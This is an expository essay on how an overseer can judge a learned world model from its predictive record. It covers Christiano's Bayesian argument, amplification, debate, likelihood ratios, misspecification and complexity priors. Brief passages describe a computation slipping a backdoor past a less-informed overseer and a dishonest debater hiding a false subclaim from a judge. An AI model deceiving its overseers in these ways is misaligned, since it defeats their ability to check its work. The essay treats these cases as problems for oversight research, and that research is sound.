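# Judging a Learned World Model by Its Predictions: The Bayesian Argument and How an Overseer Can Check It

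## What it means to judge a learned model by its predictions

A learned world model is a program that represents some situation and predicts what people will observe in it. It comes from machine-learning training rather than a programmer's design. Training in effect searches through a great many candidate programs (in practice, settings of a neural network's numerical weights) and keeps one that predicted the past data well. The developers then run that program on questions whose answers nobody has yet.

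The overseer, who may be a person, a team, or a person working with AI assistance, has to decide whether to believe the program's output. The overseer did not write the program's rules and may be unable to follow them, but does have the predictive record, meaning the program's past predictions together with what people then observed. A good record is some reason for belief, but it is harder to say how strongly the overseer should believe, and what exactly. Bayesian reasoning is one way to work this out.

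Suppose that every evening for three years, a program has given a probability of rain for the next day at one weather station. The overseer considers the hypothesis that the program is accurate, meaning that its stated probabilities are right to within a few percentage points. The prior is the probability the overseer gives this hypothesis before looking at the record. The likelihood is how probable those three years of wet and dry days would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability the hypothesis deserves once the record is in. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior goes up with the prior and the likelihood, and goes down when other hypotheses account for the same days just as well.

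### Christiano's argument

In *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, applied this pattern to learned programs in general. He called the piece's definitions preliminary. He considers a computation C that goes through programs until it finds one, f, that successfully predicts the answers to a set of historical questions, and then uses f to predict the answers to future questions. He compares C with a reasoner that tries to learn everything C can be said to know. His usual candidate for this reasoner is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a human answers a question with the help of copies of the same human, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. Nobody can build HCH, which is an idealisation of what a very large, well-organised team of people could work out.

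In the case that matters most here, f answers a question by simulation. It sets up the relevant physical situation, applies a dynamics model M (a set of rules for how the situation changes from one moment to the next), and reads the answer off the state that results. People outside expect f's simulated states to be informative because f has predicted well. Christiano wants HCH to reach the same view by its own reasoning, in three steps:

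1. HCH can also compute the consequences of M, so it can hopefully establish that P(observations | M is accurate) is high.
2. By Bayes' theorem, M is then probably accurate.
3. HCH uses M itself to compute physical states, and so gains the information that f was using.

The word "hopefully" is Christiano's. He gives the argument in a few sentences, without a prior, a number or a list of rival hypotheses. He also doesn't say what M is supposed to be accurate about. The last step works only if M is accurate about the physical states it simulates, because HCH goes on to use those states. But the record contains only f's answers to the historical questions. If those questions were all about where a ball lands, the record would contain its landing points but not its spin in mid-flight.

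Beside this Christiano puts a simpler case, in which f makes a short series of deductions. It starts from facts in the context and adds some axioms, such as the rules of poker, or the generalisation that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Then it gives an answer consistent with whatever it has deduced. HCH can follow along, find that the observations are probable given the axioms, infer by Bayes that the axioms are probably true, and repeat the deductions to arrive at everything f concluded. The shape of the argument is the same. The gain in simplicity comes from the intermediate statements, which are already sentences about Bob and about cards, so the overseer can read each of them and compare it with other things it knows. (Christiano adds that a deductive program might use alien concepts too, and then this advantage disappears.)

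A simulation may not explicitly represent the facts an overseer wants to know. Christiano's extreme example is an atom-by-atom simulation of a room with two people, Alice and Bob. The simulation arguably holds extensive information about them, but it contains only atoms. Even an overseer who has established that the atoms move correctly can't learn anything about Alice without a bridging hypothesis, which is a proposed translation from the model's internal states to facts in the overseer's own terms.

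Christiano distinguishes trust based on a program's track record from trust that is justified in other ways. People write code and rely on it after modest testing because they understand why it should work. An automated mathematician that outputs only proofs which pass a proof checker deserves trust mainly because of the checker, regardless of its history. A trained agent might likewise reason its way to a new method and adopt it with little or no testing. In that case, Christiano would have the overseer first learn what the agent knows, including why it expects the method to work, and then judge the method with that knowledge. He was tentatively optimistic about this approach. He worried more about opaque computation that "just works", where the track record is nearly all the evidence the overseer has.

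### Why the overseer should know what the model knows

The worry behind all this is that an overseer that knows less than the system it is checking can approve something that the system's own information would have ruled out. In an exchange under the post, Christiano gives the example of a computation that proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor through which an attacker could take control. An overseer with all the knowledge that went into the design would know about the backdoor, as long as the backdoor would really work, but one that lacks some of that knowledge may see nothing wrong with the computer.

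Christiano wants a question-answering system A to be universal, which informally means that A is better informed than any computation C of limited size. No fixed A can be universal, because there is always a larger computation with more sophisticated beliefs. He therefore lets A grow with C, writes it as A[C], and aims for A[C] to need only slightly more computing power than C. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on C's complexity, while in the practical version it may also inspect C, for instance by looking at a neural network's weights and activations throughout training.

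Search makes universality hard to achieve. Without search, A could adopt any of C's heuristics that deserve trust and ignore the rest. But suppose C takes a set of labelled images, searches for a simple program that predicts the labels, and runs that program on a new image. Because the program worked on the old images, we can expect what it detects in the new one (a curve typical of dogs, say) to be correct in some respects, even if nobody understands the program. A therefore cannot dismiss that information as a lucky guess. It has to recover what the program has detected and also find a reason to believe it. Christiano proposes the Bayesian argument as that reason.

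"Better informed" needs a definition, and the obvious one fails. Christiano points out that no set of beliefs will be closer to the truth than another on every single quantity: even someone who learns a true fact, and changes nothing else, will almost certainly move the wrong way on some questions. So he defines the comparison from the standpoint of a judge. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the judge's own expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for those of the overseer and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for those that someone ascribes to the model. Then $\mathbb{E}^1$ epistemically dominates $\mathbb{E}^2$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple piece of information $\Phi$ about the two sets of expectations,

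$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)].$$

The left side is the judge's best estimate of $X$ after learning $\Phi$. The right side is the judge's best guess, given the same information, of the overseer's estimate of $X$. Suppose $X$ is tomorrow's rainfall, and the judge learns that the overseer expects about 2 mm and the model predicts about 10 mm. Under domination, the judge also expects about 2 mm. The model's figure doesn't change the judge's estimate, because the judge assumes the overseer has already accounted for any useful information in it.

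The definition has weaknesses, and Christiano names several himself. It is relative to the judge, so it supports only the claim that "we do not expect the model to fool the overseer", not a guarantee that it won't. It also requires the overseer to know every fact the judge knows. When a reader asked about a random number that the judge has just thought up, for which the equation cannot hold, Christiano agreed that a definition without this requirement would be better. The word "ascribes" is also imprecise, because a computation does not come with a list of its beliefs. One can take its answers at face value, or assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position, or ask how its output would have differed had the facts been different. Christiano wants the overseer to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method would yield, where reasonable means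 roughly that the method doesn't do the hard work itself. He calls this the biggest source of informality in the post.

### Amplification and debate

HCH is out of reach, so the practical candidates for a well-informed overseer are training schemes that approximate it or play a similar role. One is amplification, in which a human answers a hard question by splitting it among many copies of a model in training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the procedure. A human H receives a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to the current model X one at a time, and composes a final answer. X is then trained to predict the answers that H and X produce together. At first X answers at random and H does all the work. Once X has learned simple answers, H can combine them into slightly better ones, which X learns in turn.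 If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H. The human never needs to see all of a long document or a large model, because each subquestion can concern a small part of it.

The experiments support less than the proposal needs. Christiano and colleagues trained X on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and it learned them almost as fast as it did from correct answers. But a hand-coded algorithm split the questions in place of the human. The researchers say the results give no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world questions, which an overseer would need to do to check a world model.

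Debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), has the same aim but a different method. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks one winner and one loser. The method relies on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. A weak judge might use debate to settle a question it could never work through, such as how many primes there are below some huge number. Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Two debaters who disagree about the outcome of a long deterministic simulation can use the same kind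 of halving to narrow their dispute to one step.

Irving and colleagues show that debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge is limited to polynomial-time computation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. They call this result an analogy because real debaters do not play perfectly. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels.

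The obfuscated arguments problem has since cast doubt on the central claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard subclaims so that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both debaters know that there is a false one. The paper's protocol avoids this for problems that split into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers another protocol, with worst-case guarantees, under which honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Both results are about idealised debates. The problem affects the first step of the Bayesian argument, because "these observations are probable if M is accurate" can itself be a claim with many parts, any one of which might contain the error.

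### Three conclusions a record might support

Even if the overseer calculates a high posterior, alone or with assistance, what it means depends on the hypothesis. "The model is accurate" can mean at least three things, and the rain forecaster example shows how much they differ.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts well on cases like past ones. Here that means predicting tomorrow's rain at the same station, in the same climate, with the same instruments. Three years of forecasts test this directly, provided nobody used those days to choose the forecaster. The overseer needs more days of the same sort that were not used in training, and some reason to think tomorrow will be like them.

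Another claim is that the model's internal states describe the world correctly. Suppose the forecaster computes an intermediate number that its developers interpret as the humidity three kilometres up. A good record of forecasting rain is at best indirect evidence that this number is right, because a program that had learned only from season and wind direction might forecast rain about as well without representing humidity at all. To check the claim, an overseer needs a way to translate the number into a physical quantity and something to compare it with, such as weather balloon readings. Christiano's argument requires this claim when HCH then uses M for its physical states.

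The overseer may also want to conclude that the model will predict well in new conditions, such as at a station in the mountains or at the same station after the climate has shifted. The old record may not show this, because every day in it came from the old conditions. Correct internal states would help but would not be enough. The forecaster could have the humidity exactly right and still go wrong in the mountains, where the same humidity brings more rain because the slopes force the air upwards. The relevant evidence is a trial under the new conditions or, if nobody can run one in time, reason to think that whatever made the earlier forecasts succeed also operates under the new conditions.

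## From the probability of the observations to the probability of the model

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano gets from "the observations are probable if M is accurate" to "M is probably accurate" with the words "Bayes implies". Bayes's theorem allows a step of this kind, but it also requires the prior probability that M is accurate and the probability of the same observations if M is not accurate. An overseer who leaves out either one can't conclude anything about M.

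### Odds and bits

Let H be the hypothesis that M is accurate about next-day rain at one station, let ¬H be its denial, and let D be the record. Bayes's theorem applies to both:

$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(H)\,P(D\mid H)}{P(D)},\qquad P(\neg H\mid D)=\frac{P(\neg H)\,P(D\mid \neg H)}{P(D)}.$$

Dividing the equation for H by the equation for ¬H removes $P(D)$ and leaves

$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(\neg H\mid D)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \neg H)}.$$

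The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Turing (2015) called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War, and illustrated it with invented medical figures. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, and two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the men who die of something else. The prior odds that a man died of heart failure are 1 to 4. Learning that he died in bed multiplies those odds by a factor of (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3, which gives posterior odds of 2 to 3. Dying in bed is evidence for heart failure, but heart failure is still less likely than some other cause.

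A long record means a long product of factors, so Turing took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In base 2 the unit is the bit:

$$\log_2(\text{posterior odds})=\log_2(\text{prior odds})+\log_2\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \neg H)}.$$

One bit of evidence doubles the odds, ten bits multiply them by about a thousand, and twenty bits by about a million. Turing's unit was the deciban, and ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, puts a bit at 3.01 decibans in *Weight of Evidence*. He thought one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

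### A hundred forecasts

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the forecaster calls "rain" or "dry" each evening, and a correct call is a hit. Under H, each call now has a 90% chance of being a hit, whatever happened on other days. Over 100 days the forecaster gets 90 hits.

The likelihood of that exact sequence of hits and misses under H is $0.9^{90}\times 0.1^{10}$, or about 1 in 130 trillion. This is a tiny number, even though 90 hits is just what H would lead anyone to expect. Every particular sequence of a hundred days is improbable, so a low likelihood is no mark against H by itself. (An overseer who considers only the number of hits gets a likelihood of 13% instead. But counting multiplies the likelihood under every such hypothesis by the same number of orderings, so the ratios don't change.)

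A high likelihood does not by itself support a hypothesis either. The hypothesis "the weather was bound to turn out exactly as it did on each of these hundred days" has a likelihood of 1, and anyone can write such a hypothesis after the fact for any record. The likelihood has to be compared with those of other hypotheses. According to the law of likelihood, which *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) attributes to the philosopher Ian Hacking, data are better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if they are more probable under the first. *Statistics, Foundations of*, an encyclopedia entry, applies the same point to significance tests, where an improbable observation counts seriously against a hypothesis only if it is less probable under that hypothesis than under the alternative.

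Take a coin-tosser as the alternative, with a 50% chance of a hit each day. Each hit adds $\log_2(0.9/0.5)=0.85$ bits in favour of H, and each miss subtracts 2.32 bits. Ninety hits and ten misses come to 76.3 − 23.2 = 53.1 bits. If the alternative is instead a moderately good forecaster with a 70% hit rate, each hit adds only 0.36 bits and each miss subtracts 1.58, for a total of 16.8 bits. The posterior then depends on the prior:

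| Alternative to H | Evidence for H | Posterior odds on H, from a prior of 1/2 | Posterior odds on H, from a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% hits (coin) | 53.1 bits | 10¹⁶ to 1 | 10¹⁰ to 1 |
| 70% hits | 16.8 bits | 110,000 to 1 | 1 to 9 |

Suppose an overseer gives H a prior probability of one in a million. The same record leaves the overseer practically certain of H if the only alternative is a coin, but only about 10% confident if the alternative is a 70% forecaster. A prior this low is not unreasonable, since Christiano expects the prior of a bare claim that some program predicts well to fall with the program's complexity.

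In practice ¬H covers many alternatives, and its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by their prior probabilities. If the overseer splits ¬H evenly between the coin and the 70% forecaster, the coin contributes almost nothing to the average, and the evidence for H is 17.8 bits, only one bit more than against the 70% forecaster alone. Beating weak alternatives therefore adds little evidence for M if a strong one remains. The hundred days favour H over an even stronger alternative, an 85% forecaster, by only 1.6 bits, or about 3 to 1. At that rate the overseer would need some 630 days to reach a thousand to one. After a hundred days the overseer can tell that the hit rate is far above 70%, but not whether it is 85% or 90%, which is one reason to state a tolerance when calling M accurate.

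Good reports Turing's result that the factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1, which limits how often a record can mislead. For the coin-tosser, a hit multiplies the odds on H by 1.8 and a miss by 0.2, and the two average to 1. A coin-tosser therefore has at most one chance in $2^k$ of building up $k$ bits in favour of H, so its chance of reaching 53 bits is at most about one in 10¹⁶. This bound applies to a forecaster chosen before the hundred days began, but not to one that a training process selected from a vast number of programs for its score on those same days.

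### What the hypothesis has to include

The overseer could compute a likelihood for H because H gave a probability for every hit, but many world models give no probabilities. Suppose M is a deterministic simulation of the atmosphere, and its output for tomorrow's high is 14.0°C. If "M is accurate about daily highs" means that every output is exactly right, then a thermometer reading of 14.1°C has probability zero under that hypothesis, and a single such reading would permanently refute it.

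To get a usable likelihood, the overseer has to add an error model, which is a statement of how far the observations scatter around M's outputs. A common choice is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, under which an error of $r$ degrees has the density

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The choice of σ can decide the result. Let the alternative to M be the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 5°C, and take a day on which M is off by 1°C and the seasonal average by 5°C. With σ = 1°C for M, the day gives 2.3 bits in M's favour. With σ = 0.1°C, it gives about 66 bits against M, although M's output is the same and was much the closer of the two. The overseer is testing M and the error model together, and either could be to blame for a bad score. (A sensible remedy is to treat σ as unknown and average over a range of values.)

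Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe such choices as a balance between accurate representation and tractable mathematics. They say few statisticians would think the number that sets the shape of an error distribution is as real as the number of rats in Baltimore, which statisticians once estimated in a well-known survey.

A model of one part of the world also needs assumptions about the rest. M may cover the air above the station, while the record consists of readings from a rain gauge. Suppose M gives a 99% chance of rain and the gauge reads zero. If the gauge always works, that reading had a probability of 0.01. If leaves block the gauge on one rainy day in fifty, the probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.03. In general, the overseer has to sum over everything the record leaves out:

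$$P(D\mid H)=\sum_u P(D\mid u,H)\,P(u\mid H),$$

where $u$ runs over the possible states of the gauge and of anything else that neither M nor the record covers.

Christiano's simulating program f needs such assumptions too, because its answers depend on how it sets up the situation as well as on the dynamics model. A bad set-up can lead to wrong answers even when the dynamics model is accurate. An error in the set-up can also cancel an error in the dynamics, at least on the questions in the record, so a good score supports the combination more directly than it supports the dynamics model alone.

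### Days that depend on one another

To add up the bits day by day, the overseer has to assume that, under each hypothesis, one day's result doesn't change the probability of another's. Without that assumption the likelihood follows the chain rule:

$$P(D_1,\dots,D_n\mid H)=P(D_1\mid H)\,P(D_2\mid D_1,H)\cdots P(D_n\mid D_1,\dots,D_{n-1},H).$$

The evidence from each new day is then the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities that take the earlier days into account. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft textbook chapter, warns against confusing this kind of independence with a lack of physical influence. The apple crop doesn't affect the peach crop, but somebody who hears of a bad year for apples will expect fewer peaches.

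Suppose the hundred days consist of 20 spells of five days. The weather stays the same throughout a spell, and the forecaster repeats their call. If the call is right on day one, it is right on the other four days, whether the forecaster has skill or is tossing a coin once per spell. Those four hits have probability 1 under both hypotheses, so they add $\log_2 1=0$ bits.

So the 90 hits amount to 18 correct spells out of 20, and the evidence against the coin is 10.6 bits instead of 53.1. The likelihood ratio falls from 10¹⁶ to about 1,600. From a prior of one in a million, an overseer who counts days becomes nearly certain of H, while an overseer who counts spells gives H a probability of less than 0.2%. Counting days instead of spells multiplies the bits by five, which raises the likelihood ratio to the fifth power.

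Real weather lies somewhere between daily independence and perfect five-day spells, and the overseer can estimate how much yesterday's result says about today's. A set of historical questions needs the same care if fifty of them turn on a single event. Turing treated the letters in a column of cipher text as independent, knowing that this was not quite right, because it made the sums easy and did little harm there. The harm grows with the length of the record. (Ignoring dependence can also understate the evidence, if M alone predicts how one day's weather will follow from another's.)

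### When every candidate is false

The posterior probabilities of the hypotheses on a list add up to 1, so one of them can come out nearly certain even if they are all false. Turing noticed this in one of his own examples, where three messages in a new cipher all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He put the prior probability of a rule fixing those letters at about 1 in 5,000,000. The chance of three such coincidences without a rule is 1 in 676³, so the posterior odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. He then called the argument partly fallacious, because it allowed only for this rule and random letters. The rule might hold for that day only, or VG might stand for a common pair such as TH. He wrote that one must always remember "the possibility of there being other theories not yet suggested".

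*Elementary Hypothesis Testing* has a warehouse with unlabelled boxes of widgets from eleven machines. Ten of the machines make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a tester takes fifty widgets from one box and finds all fifty defective. Each defective widget doubles the odds that the box came from the worst machine, so the evidence is 50 bits and the posterior odds are about 10¹⁴ to 1. But nobody would believe that only a third of that box is defective, because a machine with that defect rate would produce fifty bad widgets in a row about once in 10²⁴ tries. If the tester adds the hypothesis of a broken machine that makes 99% defective widgets, with a prior of one in a million, the posterior odds favor the broken machine over the eleventh machine by 62 bits.

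Which false candidate wins depends on a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $q$ is the true distribution of an observation $x$ and $p$ is a candidate's distribution, then

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

This is the average number of bits by which one observation favours the truth over the candidate. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For independent observations, the evidence for candidate $a$ over candidate $b$ grows on average by $D(q\,\|\,p_b)-D(q\,\|\,p_a)$ bits per observation. After a long record, the candidate with the smallest divergence therefore usually has nearly all the posterior probability.

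The closest candidate can still be a bad one. If the forecaster's true hit rate is 80% and the only candidates are 90% and 70%, their divergences are 0.064 and 0.037 bits a day. After a thousand days the 70% hypothesis leads by 27 bits, or about 10⁸ to 1, even though it is wrong by ten percentage points. Now suppose the forecaster is right on 95% of summer days and 65% of winter days, and the overseer considers only hit rates that stay constant all year. The posterior then settles on the yearly average of 80%, which is too low for every summer day and too high for every winter day. Anyone who relies on it in winter will see 35 misses in a hundred days instead of the 20 they expected. Gelman and Shalizi make the general point that the candidates with the highest expected likelihood may be far from the truth about the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even give the best predictions.

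The posterior may also never settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that a posterior over false candidates ends up confined to a certain set, which can contain more than one point, and that it need not converge. For example, suppose a forecaster has a 50% chance of being right each day, but the only candidate hypotheses put that chance at 40% or 60%. Each hit adds 0.58 bits to the log-odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis and each miss subtracts the same amount, so the log-odds follow a random walk. After ten thousand days they typically favour one of the two false hypotheses by dozens of bits, and if the record goes on long enough they will switch to favouring the other.

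Some theorems rule out worse behaviour under certain conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the least divergence, provided the prior gives enough weight to the region around them and the set of candidates is not too rich.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple problem where Bayesian inference fails to do this. Each data point depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1 and $y$ is noise around zero. On tails, both are zero. The candidates are polynomial curves of various degrees, each of which assumes the same amount of noise at every $x$. One of them, the flat line $y=0$, has a substantial prior and the least divergence from the truth, and no other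 candidate predicts better in squared error. It is still false, because the real noise varies with $x$. In the experiments, the posterior moved to more and more complex candidates as the data accumulated, and its predictions were poor. Other kinds of input gave essentially the same results. When the noise was constant, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well.

This happens because a mixture of many curves can give the data a higher probability than any single curve does, even the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen correct for it by raising the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, which they learn from the data. This multiplies the evidence in bits by η. In one of their examples η was about 0.4, at which 53 bits would count as 21. They say further study is needed to tell whether real data produce the same failure. An overseer of a learned model still has some reason to worry, because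 training considers a great many flexible candidates and people often choose the error model for convenience.

### Testing the fit directly

Gelman and Shalizi think we should stop relying on the posterior probabilities of models. In social science, they say, everyone agrees that all the models in use are false, so it makes little sense to ask which one is probably true. Adding "none of the above" to the list of models does not help much, because it's unclear what likelihood that hypothesis should have, and including it can change the posterior a great deal. They would rather fit a model and then look for the particular ways it fails.

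Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The analyst simulates many records from the fitted model, picks some summary $T$ of a record, and finds how often the simulated records have a more extreme $T$ than the real one:

$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})>T(y)\mid y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the real record and $y^{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated one of the same size. According to *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021), the observed data should look plausible under the predictions of an adequate model.

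Such a check can find faults that the comparison with a coin would miss. Suppose the forecaster's ten misses came on consecutive days. Under H, the days are independent, so the order of hits and misses does not affect the likelihood, and the evidence against the coin is still 53.1 bits. Let $T$ be the longest run of misses. In records simulated from H, the longest run is one or two days about nine times in ten, and a run of ten or more has a probability of roughly 1 in 120 million. The overseer can conclude that something is wrong with H without having an alternative hypothesis. The forecaster may always get a certain kind of weather wrong, and the next ten days of it could bring ten more misses.

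Gelman and Shalizi give an example from their research on American voting. They first fitted a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. They plotted its curves against the survey responses and saw that the fit was poor, so they let the effect vary by state. In the new model, rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. They also point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

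Passing a check supports a model only to the extent that the check can detect errors. The forecaster with the ten-day run, for instance, would pass a check on the total number of misses. Gelman and Shalizi therefore look for tests that a false model would probably fail.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, accepts the need for checks and agrees that a posterior only shows which candidates are less bad than the others. But he objects to rejecting a model because of a $T$ invented for the purpose. He generated 50 data points from a curve with occasional outliers and fitted a straight line. A check for upward curvature gave a probability of 0.116, too high to reject the line by the usual standards. But when he added a curvature term to the model, its estimate was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, clearly different from zero. He then cherry-picked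 a $T$ to show an odd twist in the outliers, and got a probability of 0.032 against the model that had produced the data. He advises using a check to notice a problem, then writing the suspected pattern into a larger model and estimating that model in the ordinary Bayesian way.

For the ten-day run, the larger model could let misses cluster, with a 1% chance of a miss after a hit and a 90% chance after another miss. The long-run hit rate is still about 91%, but the log probability of the actual record is about 34 bits higher than under H. The overseer thought of this hypothesis only after seeing the record, so it deserves a low prior. Even if the prior odds are a million to one against it relative to H, the posterior odds favor it by 14 bits.

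Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) take a similar position in *The humble Bayesian*. They keep Bayesian confirmation of hypotheses as the central method, and want the analyst to check whether the model is good enough to support conclusions about the real world.

In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) admit that they have no settled rule for when a discrepancy is large enough to matter. They also ask how one could program an artificial intelligence to do the whole job. They think it could fit models and can just about imagine it expanding them, but it would seem to need a little person inside to compare the simulated data with the real data. They allow that this comparison could itself be Bayesian, as Kruschke suggests. With the rain record, a human overseer can make the comparison by marking the misses on a calendar. If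 M predicts thousands of quantities, someone first has to decide which to plot.

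## How complexity lowers the prior and raises the evidence required

The overseer of the rain forecaster started from a prior of one half in one case and one in a million in another, but had no reason for either number. An overseer needs a reason for the prior on a learned model, because training could have returned any of an enormous number of other programs, and the overseer's probabilities for all of them can't add up to more than 1.

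### One unit of probability, many programs

Suppose each hypothesis is that a particular program computes the true probabilities of rain, and no two of the programs compute the same probabilities. At most one hypothesis is true, so no more than a million of them can have a prior of one in a million or higher. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits. If most of those strings are programs that compute different probabilities, nearly all of the corresponding hypotheses must have tiny priors, whether or not the overseer prefers simple theories.

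Description length turns this into a number. A model's description length is the number of bits it takes to write the model down in a fixed language. Suppose no complete program in the language is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a program ends. Kraft's inequality then holds for the lengths $\ell(x)$ of all the programs $x$:

$$\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)}\le 1.$$

A language with the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. An overseer can therefore give every $k$-bit model a prior of $2^{-k}$ without the priors summing to more than 1. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that, conversely, any probability distribution $Q$ defines a code in which $x$ takes $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits, and that this code is optimal to within one bit. So an overseer who gives M a prior of one in a million has in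 effect chosen a language in which M takes 20 bits.

A model's description length depends on the language used to describe it. Someone who designs the language after seeing M can include a single symbol that means M, which reduces M's description length to almost nothing. The overseer therefore has to fix the language before looking at the record. Two reasonable languages can still give different lengths, but the difference is limited. If $c$ bits of language A are enough to write an interpreter for language B, no model is more than about $c$ bits longer in A than in B. With a 10,000-bit interpreter, the extra length could be ten times the length of a 1,000-bit model, but at most about 0.001% of the length of a billion-bit model.

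The prior $2^{-k}$ applies to the claim that one particular program gives the true probabilities. "M is accurate about next-day rain" is a weaker claim, because two different programs can both be right nine days in ten, so its prior can be higher. An explanation of why M works can also raise that prior, and in *Towards formalizing universality* Christiano expects a Bayesian to look for such an explanation.

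### A thousand bits and a billion bits

Suppose M takes 1,000 bits to write down and gets 90% of its daily calls right, and the only alternative is a coin, whose description is short enough to ignore. Each hit still adds 0.848 bits in M's favour and each miss subtracts 2.322, so M gains 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits on an average day. After $n$ days,

$$\log_2(\text{posterior odds})\approx -1000+0.531\,n.$$

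M and the coin reach even odds after about 1,883 days, a little over five years. After only 38 more days, the odds favor M by a million to one. Luck can shift the break-even day by about eleven weeks either way. Nearly all of the record is needed to overcome the prior, and an overseer who checked after four years would find the odds still heavily against M.

The same calculation applies to data compression. Someone can send a friend the weather record at one bit a day, or send M first and then 0.469 bits a day to correct its predictions. The second method gives a shorter total message after about 1,883 days. It takes longer if the alternative is a simple rule that predicts fairly well. Suppose the rule "tomorrow will be like today" takes 50 bits and is right 70% of the time, so its corrections take 0.881 bits a day. M takes 950 bits more than this rule to send, and its smaller corrections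 make up the difference after about 2,300 days.

A billion-bit model with the same hit rate breaks even after 1.88 billion days, or 5.2 million years, and the next 38 days again bring the odds to a million to one. No record of daily rain could support such a model on its own. But large models usually make far more than one yes-or-no prediction a day. A language model predicts a long text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With 50,000 possible tokens, random guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a model with an average loss of 2.9 bits gains 12.7 bits per token. At that rate, a billion-bit model breaks even in fewer than 80 million tokens. If the alternative is a good model that is a billion bits smaller and has an average loss only a tenth of a bit higher, the larger model needs ten billion tokens to break even.

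### What a search can find by luck

A program that guesses at random has almost no chance of a good record if it is chosen in advance, but training searches through many programs and can select one that was lucky. A program whose calls have nothing to do with the weather has a $2^{-k}$ chance of getting $k$ fifty-fifty days right. There are $2^k$ programs of $k$ bits, so on average about one of them will have a perfect record over $k$ days of pure noise. The hundred-day record has the same problem. The chance of guessing 90 or more days correctly out of 100 is about 1 in $2^{56}$, so a search through all the 56-bit programs would probably find one that does this well on weather that nobody can predict.

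The complexity prior corrects for this. The lucky 56-bit program has 53 bits of evidence in its favour and a prior of $2^{-56}$, so its posterior odds are about 1 to 7. The correction also works for programs of every length at once. Turing's result, which Good reported, gives a $k$-bit program that is no better than a coin at most one chance in $2^{k+20}$ of building up $k+20$ bits in its favour. By Kraft's inequality, these chances add up to at most $2^{-20}$ over all the programs in the language. So if the weather is a series of coin tosses, there is less than one chance in a million that any program will beat the coin by 20 bits more than its own description length. This bound holds however many programs the search tried and however it chose them.

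Memorising the record doesn't help either. A programmer could improve M's score by adding "except on day 1,204, when it will be dry". That exception turns one miss into a hit, which gains 3.2 bits, but naming one day out of 1,883 takes about 11 bits.

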